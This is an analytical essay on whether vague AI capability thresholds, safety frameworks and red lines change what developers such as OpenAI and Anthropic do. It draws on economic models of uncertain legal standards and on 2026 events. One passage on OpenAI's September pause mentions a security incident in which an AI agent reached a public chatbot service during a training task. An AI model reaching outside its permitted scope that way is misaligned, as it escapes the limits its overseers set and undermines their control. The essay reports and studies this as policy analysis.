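# Do vague capability thresholds and red lines change what AI developers and regulators do?

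## What makes a threshold vague, and how one could still change behaviour

A capability threshold is a stated level of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do at which some action should follow, such as further tests, stronger safeguards or a halt to training. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, began publishing such thresholds in 2023. Governments have since passed laws that refer to them, and campaigners have called for red lines, which are thresholds presented as never to be crossed. Many of these limits have no number, test or fixed consequence. There are only a few years of evidence on whether such limits change what AI developers and regulators do. Central banks, bank supervisors and pollution inspectors have issued loosely worded warnings for much longer, and economists have measured what happened next.

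On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses human abilities. The post doesn't specify a level for these limits. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot, in remarks reported in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

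OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and a lower value means better prediction. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. These figures come from OpenAI's internal code and outsiders cannot check them, according to the Greek trade outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A perplexity value also does not correspond to a known danger. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

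OpenAI says a developer should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing a threshold, but it does not define "sufficient" or say what would happen to a company that went ahead without them. Its post leaves society to decide the ultimate level, and InfoCom notes that the post does not settle enforcement or the role of governments.

A threshold is vague if it leaves open its level, how to measure it, what happens when a model crosses it, or who decides. It can be exact in one respect and vague in another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, has a "Critical" level for self-improving AI, which includes speeding up AI progress to five times the 2024 pace. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development at that level until adequate safeguards exist, but OpenAI itself decides whether these conditions are met.

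Aviation offers an example of a precise threshold. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a post on the OECD's AI website about an expert meeting at the AI Action Summit, cites this figure and describes the difficulties of setting a similar one for AI. AI systems change constantly, there are few past accidents to count, and a general-purpose system can do harm in ways that are hard to estimate. Some participants countered that the nuclear industry was also young when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

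Most developers base their thresholds on capabilities as a compromise. Limits on training compute are easy to measure but track danger poorly, while limits on risk itself track danger best but require estimates that nobody can yet make reliably. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, gives this reasoning in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which still lists how to determine whether a threshold has been crossed as an open question. A common threshold for biological weapons is that a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make one. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) accept that the phrase describes a real concern but find it too imprecise to enforce consistently.

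### Who draws the line

A developer can bind itself through a safety framework, a published policy that ties capability thresholds to tests and safeguards. The tests are capability evaluations, which probe whether a model can do something dangerous. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI therefore sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results. A company may still judge its own model strictly. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which led to stricter safeguards. But a developer can also rewrite its own framework, making a threshold tighter or looser. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework by August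 2026, after Astra came close to the Critical level, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

A government that sets a threshold for developers can attach a legal penalty, but it often lacks monitoring capacity, the ability of someone other than the developer to find out whether the line has been crossed. Enforcement capacity is the legal power, staff and will to penalise a developer that crosses it. California's Senate Bill 53 shows how a threshold can remain vague even when the statute contains numbers. According to Jackson and colleagues, the law describes catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and then requires developers to define and assess the thresholds themselves. The law therefore quantifies the harm but leaves each developer to specify what capability would produce it.

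Rivals or states can also make commitments to each other, with no court above them to enforce the terms. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and 27 nations and the European Union signed a ministerial statement. In such arrangements each party has to monitor the others, and often its only sanction is to stop complying too. OpenAI complains that it makes weighty safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories hold to comparable standards.

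### Three ways a vague line could work

The most familiar mechanism is fear of a penalty. A developer that does not know where the threshold is may still hold back if it expects to be caught and penalized for crossing it. The penalty can be a fine, a forced withdrawal of a product, or the loss of customers and staff.

A threshold with no penalty behind it can also change behaviour, because others can use it to predict what its author will probably do. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement in December 2025 that it was planning as though each new model could reach "High", the second-highest level of its framework, in cybersecurity. Nobody had shown that a model was at that level, but network defenders could start preparing and customers could expect restrictions. A developer goes further with precautionary activation,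 when it applies a threshold's safeguards because it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. How much others can learn from such statements depends on the developer's record. Axios notes that OpenAI gave a similar warning about biological weapons in June 2025 and in July released ChatGPT Agent, which it did rate "High", so people have some reason to take its next warning seriously.

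Officials rely on the same mechanism in verbal intervention, when they try to change behaviour with a statement alone, without using the power behind it. If the statement names no level, the official stays free to do nothing, so listeners will discount it. But an official can give such a vague warning long before anyone can define a precise line.

Finally, a threshold can help rivals coordinate. Several developers may each prefer to slow down if the others do too, and they then need a stopping point they all recognise, perhaps more than they need a punishment. Under Pachocki's proposal, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes it, laboratories would commit not to cross shared limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone.

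Vagueness probably harms this mechanism the most. If one laboratory interprets the limit more loosely than another, the stricter one will see a breach and may stop complying itself. Using perplexity does not fully remove this danger. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki concedes that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls pretraining loss, the same measure in another form, an excellent research tool with three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He also published Anthropic's loss curve in return for OpenAI's. A proposal without a number thus led a rival to disclose data that laboratories rarely share, although publishing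 a curve is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a model.

### Too much caution or too little

The law has long used standards such as "reasonable care", and a firm learns what they require only when a court applies them. The economic analysis of how firms respond goes back to Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), where they argued that an uncertain standard can make a firm either too cautious or not cautious enough. Calfee and Craswell's working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), sets out the reasoning in full.

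In their model, a firm chooses a level of risky conduct, *x*. One of their examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields, where *x* rises if the railway runs more trains or spends less on spark arresters. The firm gains B(*x*) and imposes an expected harm L(*x*) on others. If *x* exceeds the legal standard, the firm pays for the whole harm; otherwise it pays nothing. Society does best at the level *s* where one more unit of risk brings as much benefit as harm, or B′(*s*) = L′(*s*). When everyone knows that the standard is *s*, the firm chooses exactly *s*, because it pays nothing up to that level and beyond it the bill grows faster than the gain.

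Now suppose that the firm knows only how likely the standard is to lie at various points. Write F(*x*) for the probability that it turns out to lie below *x*, which is also the probability that the firm will have to pay. The expected payoff becomes B(*x*) − F(*x*)L(*x*), and the effect on it of a little more risk, starting from *s*, is

[1 − F(*s*)] L′(*s*) − F′(*s*) L(*s*).

The part before the minus sign is positive. It reflects the chance that the firm escapes liability and leaves others to bear the extra harm, which encourages it to go too far. The part after the minus sign reflects an incentive towards excessive caution that older work on deterrence tended to overlook. By going slightly less far, the firm lowers its chance of having to pay anything at all, and if it escapes liability it avoids the entire payment. The firm stops short of *s* if the whole expression is negative and goes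 past *s* if it is positive.

Calfee and Craswell show that errors in both directions do not cancel out, even when the possible standards are spread symmetrically around the best level. Overcaution is likely when the best level of risk is fairly high. Undercaution is most likely when the best level is close to zero, because the expected harm at that point is small, and so are the expected damages that taking more care would avoid. The acceptable probability of an AI-assisted catastrophe is presumably close to zero, so the model gives little reason to expect that vagueness alone will make developers careful.

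Firms' incentives also depend on how the penalty is calculated. If a firm pays only for the harm beyond what the standard would have allowed, a slight breach costs it almost nothing, so it has no incentive to be overcautious and still has an incentive to go too far. A regulator creates the same kind of incentives if it responds to small breaches with a mild letter and to larger ones more severely. If every violator pays the same fixed amount K, the expected payoff is B(*x*) − K·F(*x*), and firms are restrained only by how steeply the chance of paying rises with *x*. The basic model leaves out risk aversion, which makes firms more cautious when they must pay for all the harm they cause.

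Later writers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov regard the change in a firm's conduct as slight and the loss that uncertainty causes the firm as the larger effect. They think this loss explains why big companies will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) links the loss to targeted enforcement, in which a bigger deviation is more likely to draw a response. *Probabilistic Compliance* concludes that lower uncertainty tends to produce more compliant behaviour. If that is right, overcautious firms are possible in theory but uncommon.

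### A developer facing an uncertain line

A small example with a fixed penalty shows both outcomes. A developer gains 10 for each unit of capability it adds, up to 10 units. Crossing the line carries a penalty of 100 if detected, and the probability of detection is 0.7, so the expected penalty is 70.

If the developer knows the line is at 6, it stops there and earns 60. Going on to 10 would bring in 100 minus an expected loss of 70, leaving 30.

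Suppose instead that the line is equally likely to lie anywhere from 4 to 8. Each unit past 4 still brings 10, but it raises the chance of crossing the line by 25 percentage points, which adds 17.5 to the expected loss. The developer therefore stops at 4, where it is sure to get 40, because going to 10 would get it only 30. Moderate vagueness makes the developer more cautious than a known line would.

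A wider range, from 2 to 10, reverses the result. Each unit now raises the chance of crossing the threshold by only 12.5 percentage points. That adds 8.75 to the expected loss, which is less than the 10 the unit brings. The developer therefore goes all the way to 10, with an expected payoff of 30, compared with 20 for stopping at 2.

| Where the line may lie | Payoff for stopping at the last safe point | Payoff for going to 10 (detection 0.7) | Payoff for going to 10 (detection 0.35) | Detection probability above which the developer holds back |
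|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 6 | 60 | 30 | 65 | 0.4 |
| From 4 to 8 | 40 | 30 | 65 | 0.6 |
| From 2 to 10 | 20 | 30 | 65 | 0.8 |

When the probability of detection falls to 0.35, going to 10 yields 65, which is more than the 60 that a perfectly clear line would allow. The developer therefore ignores the line in all three cases, and making it more precise would not change that. The last column shows that the wider the range, the better detection has to be before the line restrains anyone. A higher penalty can make up for poor detection, because the developer responds to the penalty multiplied by the probability of detection, but only if somebody has the power to impose it.

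The same arithmetic covers the other two mechanisms. Suppose a regulator's warning raises the developer's estimate of the probability of detection from 0.35 to 0.7. The developer pulls back from 10 to 6 if it knows the line, and to 4 if it knows only that the line is somewhere from 4 to 8, even though nobody has paid a fine. With the widest range, the warning has no effect. Coordination can lower the developer's gain. If part of the benefit of each unit comes from keeping up with rivals, and the rivals stop, the gain per unit might drop from 10 to 5. With detection at 0.7, the developer then stops at 2 even under the widest range, because stopping there earns it 10 and going to 10 has an expected loss of 20.

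The example assumes that the developer is indifferent to risk and that the line does not move. The second assumption fails when the developer judges its own compliance. A court sets its standard independently of what a particular firm wants, but a company that interprets its own threshold can decide where the line was after seeing what its model can do. The chance of a penalty for crossing the line may then be close to zero at every level of capability, so any restraint has to come from elsewhere, such as staff, customers or a board that holds the company to its earlier statements.

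### What counts as a change in behaviour

Outsiders seldom see a developer's estimates of what it would gain by crossing a threshold and how likely it is to be detected, so they have to judge the threshold's effect from what the developer did and when. A change in behaviour counts as an effect of the threshold only if the developer gave something up, the change came after the threshold was announced, and an incident, a rival or a law does not explain it better. The developer must have given something up because a company can publish a policy or repeat a promise without changing anything else. The change is timed from the announcement because a developer may slow down well before it reaches the threshold.

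OpenAI's pause of September 2026 shows how hard the last condition is to meet. The company's thresholds had been public for years when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". But the pause also followed a series of security incidents, including one in which an AI agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the company's stronger safeguards from a July incident at Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. The incidents explain the pause at least as well as any threshold does. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks and said, according to InfoCom, that it made the decision independently of any security incident. If so, security incidents don't explain the delay, but OpenAI's pause or the prospect of legislation still could.

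## What twelve developers' thresholds commit them to, and what Anthropic did at its own

The 16 developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit each promised to publish a protocol for testing their models for severe risks and limiting those risks. Four more companies joined later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and introduced the idea of such protocols in 2023, had three to compare in August 2024 and twelve by March 2025 (METR, *Common Elements*, 2025). The December edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), also lists twelve developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The summit probably sped up publication, since most of these protocols appeared in the ten months after it. But the commitments are voluntary, and the other signatories faced no penalty for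 publishing nothing.

Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, and eight give conditions under which the developer would halt development. The thresholds for biological weapons rely on qualitative wording. Anthropic's 2025 policy set its threshold at a model's ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Microsoft's "High" level includes "meaningful uplift" for someone with similar training. Google DeepMind looks for help that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale", and G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, looks for help that would enable a person with only introductory biology. These companies have identified whom they are worried about, but they have not quantified how much help is too much. Microsoft argues that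 its qualitative thresholds are more flexible while the science of assessing these risks is young.

### What an outsider can predict from a framework

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measures the twelve frameworks against practice in older high-risk industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Under its scheme, a developer first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. The developer then picks one measurable indicator of danger and another of how well its safeguards work. When the danger indicator reaches a certain value, the safeguard indicator must also reach a certain value, and if it cannot, the developer pauses. The paper turns this scheme into 65 weighted criteria and scores every framework on each.

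Anthropic came highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Immature science therefore cannot explain all of the vagueness, because on many points some competitor has already committed itself to something more definite. The gap varies a good deal between the parts of a framework:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score of a company that matched its best peer on every criterion |
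|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Thresholds belong to risk analysis and evaluation, where the best existing practices combined score only 39%. Governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision, has the widest gap, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can copy governance from other industries, while methods for analysing the risks of frontier AI may still be under development. If so, a developer has a fair excuse for leaving a number out of its threshold, but a much weaker one for not naming the person who judges whether a model has crossed it.

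The vague wording makes it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Most of the frameworks qualify major steps, including a pause, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining the risk they would accept, and their thresholds often use words like "severe" without a measurable condition. However, the scores rate documents, and Stelling and colleagues point out that a company's practice may be better or worse than its text. They also note that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

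A quantitative threshold helps only if crossing it has consequences. The developer xAI has quantitative thresholds but does not specify how a breach would lead to safeguards, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2025), a report card on AI developers from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes clauses in some developers' policies that let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that one more such model adds little danger once the capability is available. But if several companies have the clause, a single careless release can lower the standard for all of them without any company changing its policy.

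### The claim that nine of twelve companies moved their thresholds

According to a picture caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, nine of the twelve leading AI companies had set thresholds, "only to move the goalposts as competitive pressures mounted". The claim is unsourced. METR did count nine frameworks with capability thresholds, but it did not report that all nine companies had moved them.

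The caption's reference to goalposts probably comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost", but they were writing about only four companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names the same four. The caption therefore seems to combine METR's number with the institute's complaint.

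Of the other five companies in METR's count, the institute graded only xAI; its index did not cover Magic, G42, Microsoft or Amazon. It did not list xAI among the companies that had retreated, but it found no procedure there connecting a breach to a deployment decision, so xAI had little to weaken. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between revisions without clear justification. They added that outsiders struggle to tell weakening from legitimate adaptation when companies publish no log of their changes. The evidence supports only the claim that nine companies set thresholds and at least four developers later weakened what they had promised to do on reaching one, which is different from raising the threshold itself.

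### Anthropic's policy before a model reached it

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and ASL-3 to the next level of risk. If tests showed that a model was too dangerous for the safeguards in place, the policy required Anthropic to withhold the model until it had better safeguards. It also required Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them.

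Anthropic held back a model before it had any such policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. He thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences". Anthropic's later acts of restraint may therefore reflect its leaders' views as much as any written threshold.

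In 2023, Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The definition was to include both capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to them. Anthropic removed this promise in October 2024, when it revised the policy so that the levels referred to sets of safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company's main version history did not flag the removal, though a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page discussed it. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated". Anthropic later added that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepts this but notes that the thresholds were high-level and came without the detailed warning-sign tests.

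Anthropic changed the threshold about seven months before it released a model under ASL-3. The change did not lower the safeguards that ASL-3 required, but it let Anthropic train and release such a model without first saying in detail how it would recognise the next danger.

### ASL-3 in May 2025

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model for which Anthropic activated ASL-3. The company's evaluators had found that the model might be able to help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID and that, on the company's modelling, "this might be possible". Anthropic activated ASL-3 as a precaution, without claiming that the model had definitely crossed the threshold.

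Under ASL-3, Anthropic strengthened its protection of the model's weights, the numerical values that a thief could use to run the model. For example, it limited how quickly data could leave the systems that hold the weights. For deployment, it added classifiers, separate models that monitor users' questions and Claude's answers and block help with CBRN weapons. The Future of Life Institute later counted these classifiers among the industry's constructive attempts at safety, although its panel judged such attempts inadequate overall.

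In this case the threshold did change what Anthropic did. Anthropic had described the safeguards in advance, and it put them in place when its test results came close to the threshold, although the United States had no binding rules for frontier models at the time. The threshold's vagueness seems to have made the company more cautious. METR describes the tests that Anthropic had used on an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet: trials of how much access to the model helped novices, tasks in automating the acquisition of a pathogen, and a public benchmark of biology questions. No score on any of these marks the point at which help becomes "significant", so it is hard to prove that a capable model is below the threshold. If a company has promised to add safeguards unless it can prove this, it will add them early.

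ASL-3 was a moderate burden for Anthropic. It required engineering work and blocked some requests, but the company released the model on the day it announced the safeguards. Anthropic also said it had "ruled out" a need for ASL-4. Outsiders could have assessed that judgement more easily with the warning-sign tests the company promised in 2023.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause pledge

Pausing training would have been a far greater burden, and Anthropic removed its pledge to do so before it had to honour it. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, drops the rule that training must stop if safeguards fall behind and has a Frontier Safety Roadmap in its place. The company describes the roadmap's contents as "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards", in contrast to hard commitments (quoted in Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic ditches its core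 safety promise*).

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that the world could end up less safe if careful developers paused while less careful ones carried on. The company had hoped its policy would start a "race to the top" in which rivals copied its safeguards, but it now suggested that this had not happened. It also considered the policy out of step with the anti-regulation mood in Washington. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred flexible responses to being bound by earlier commitments.

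Version 3 of Anthropic's policy keeps a conditional form of the pause. Under an appendix quoted in a reader's comment below the short story *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, if Anthropic has a lead over its rivals, it is to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. On the commenter's reading, the duty ends when the lead runs out. The old rule depended on the model and its safeguards, while the new one also depends on how far ahead Anthropic believes it is, which outsiders can estimate only roughly.

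The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change and replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Its reviewers argue that the retreats by Anthropic and the three other companies have "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The criticism has merit. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the developer at a disadvantage, and that disadvantage comes mainly from competition, so a promise that gives way to competition will tend to fail when people most need it. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* relays the argument that no developer can do much better alone, because the investors and computing suppliers who fund billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. Anthropic makes a similar argument. Both arguments imply that a threshold that would disadvantage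 a developer needs the backing of a regulator or an agreement among rivals, and that readers should have discounted the 2023 pledge from the start.

The same week, Anthropic kept two red lines, against AI-controlled weapons and against mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, had told the company to roll back its restrictions on military use or risk losing a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to give up the two red lines and lost the contract. Duffy and Eadicicco found no clear link between this dispute and the new scaling policy. The red lines name a kind of conduct, so it can be plain that a customer's demand conflicts with them, whereas deciding whether a model gives "significant" help takes a judgement that the company can adjust.

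Even these red lines proved hard to monitor. The Future of Life Institute says a reporter later pressed Amodei about the possible role of Anthropic's model in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He admitted he did not know how the model had been used, but said the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

### Models close to the upper threshold

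Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the test reports it publishes with its models, use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The company treats the lower one, CB-1, as reached, and CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, as not reached. In its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but it still placed the model below CB-2.

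That is a consistent position if the uplift concerns known weapons. The upper threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy was broader in this respect. It covered substantial uplift to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and its examples included both designing novel weapons and "substantially accelerating existing processes". A model that only sped up work on a known weapon could have met that description. Anthropic may therefore have raised its upper threshold as its models approached it, although both wordings are too vague to establish whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the older one. CB-2 has so far required nothing of Anthropic, because the company has judged that its models have not reached it.

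Anthropic did hold back Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities without human guidance. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos identified thousands of them across nearly every major operating system and browser. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had kept the model from general release from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on the company, quotes the remark. Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, in June, and the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days.

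This was a larger sacrifice than any Anthropic made under ASL-3, and it began the same month the company dropped its pledge to pause. A demonstrated capability led the company to act here. It is much less clear that a published threshold did, since the same people had delayed the first Claude without one.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

In nearly all of these cases, Anthropic tested its own model and reported the result. Amodei acknowledged the problem in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that the company's reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) took this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a developer with access much like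 an employee's, and committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever its rivals did.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun to work with such evaluators by the end of November. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of them. No threshold prompted this step. It adds monitoring capacity, which the scaling policy had mostly lacked, because a company will find it harder to reinterpret a line quietly if an outsider has seen the same test results. Amodei wants regulators to have the power to block training or deployment, but until they do, a company's management can overrule an evaluator who objects.

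### The delay of the next training run

On 30 November 2026, in the second of these essays, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the delay was meant to improve protection against theft of the company's technology and to make its models behave more reliably. The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei called the delay a precaution and said it was not prompted by even a credible concern about an incident.

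Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited the internal use of another while testing continued. In what it calls an experiment, it will wait two weeks after training a model that advances its capabilities before using that model to help develop more powerful successors. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and was moving over 100 more. Smaller research projects continued.

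None of these accounts ties the delay to a capability threshold. The delay fits the roadmap of version 3.0 better than it fits the old policy. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) links it to the roadmap's goals, which include preventing theft and sabotage, preventing dangerous uses, and making the model follow the guidelines it was trained on. Anthropic presents these goals as open to revision. The company stopped at a point it had not specified in advance, and it will decide for itself when to continue. Supporters of flexible policies can take this as evidence that a developer can still slow down after giving up a binding pledge, but it is weak evidence that the published thresholds caused the slowdown.

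Critics doubt that Anthropic slowed down much. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Meanwhile, the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading on Nasdaq. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though an index was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy. Earlier in the month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. A six-week delay may matter less to a company moving at that speed, or it may matter more if each week now brings twice the progress.

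Others question the motive behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's warnings. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators said the warnings helped the companies win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight, and came shortly before the midterm elections and the companies' planned stock-market listings. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years.

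The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights, and warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The decision therefore came at least five weeks before Amodei's essay and before OpenAI's November proposals for shared limits, so those proposals cannot have caused it, though OpenAI's September pause could have. Tech Trenches, which is skeptical of the company's safety claims, argues that Anthropic did change something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

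## OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical", and calls for a halt to development at Critical. In August 2026, the company concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, and it had to decide what to do about its pledge to halt. Anthropic had dropped a similar pledge, to pause training, six months earlier.

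OpenAI's framework of April 2025 defines the levels separately for three areas. The cybersecurity definition uses the term "zero-day exploit", a way of attacking a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention when connected to equipment |
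| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of relevant vulnerabilities | Finds and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity, with no human help, for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
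| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Fully automates AI research, which can show in a generation of progress taking one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI may release a High model only once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text did not contain that standard, but OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

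### How OpenAI decides that a model has reached a level

The definition of Critical in cybersecurity contains no number. Someone has to decide how many systems are "many", how well defended a "hardened" system is, and when an attack is "novel". The High level has the same problem. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls it "pretty vague" and points out that models might greatly strengthen human hackers before they automate anything. It also says it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need that its safeguards against misuse worked. Another commentary, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, questions whether High is set too high and how quickly models would move beyond it. OpenAI's first Critical model in cybersecurity came about seven months after its first High one.

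OpenAI starts with automated tests. Each has a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a capability level. The company can follow these with slower work, such as having experts probe the model, before making a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests the company used for High in biology. Astra scored 56% on 322 virology questions, above the 31% threshold that OpenAI had set from human experts' results. It also passed one test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, with 48% against a threshold of 36%, but failed another, with 41% against 54%. On the fourth test, of hands-on laboratory knowledge, it scored 63% and needed 80%. But Astra had refused many of these questions, and when OpenAI counted the refusals as correct to avoid underestimating the model, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology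 as a precaution and noted that laboratory studies might change the conclusion. These exact scores are stand-ins for "meaningful" assistance to a novice, which none of the four tests measures directly. The system card gives no score that marks the Critical level in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews this evidence. The leadership can decide without the group, and the board may reverse that decision.

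OpenAI can also relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

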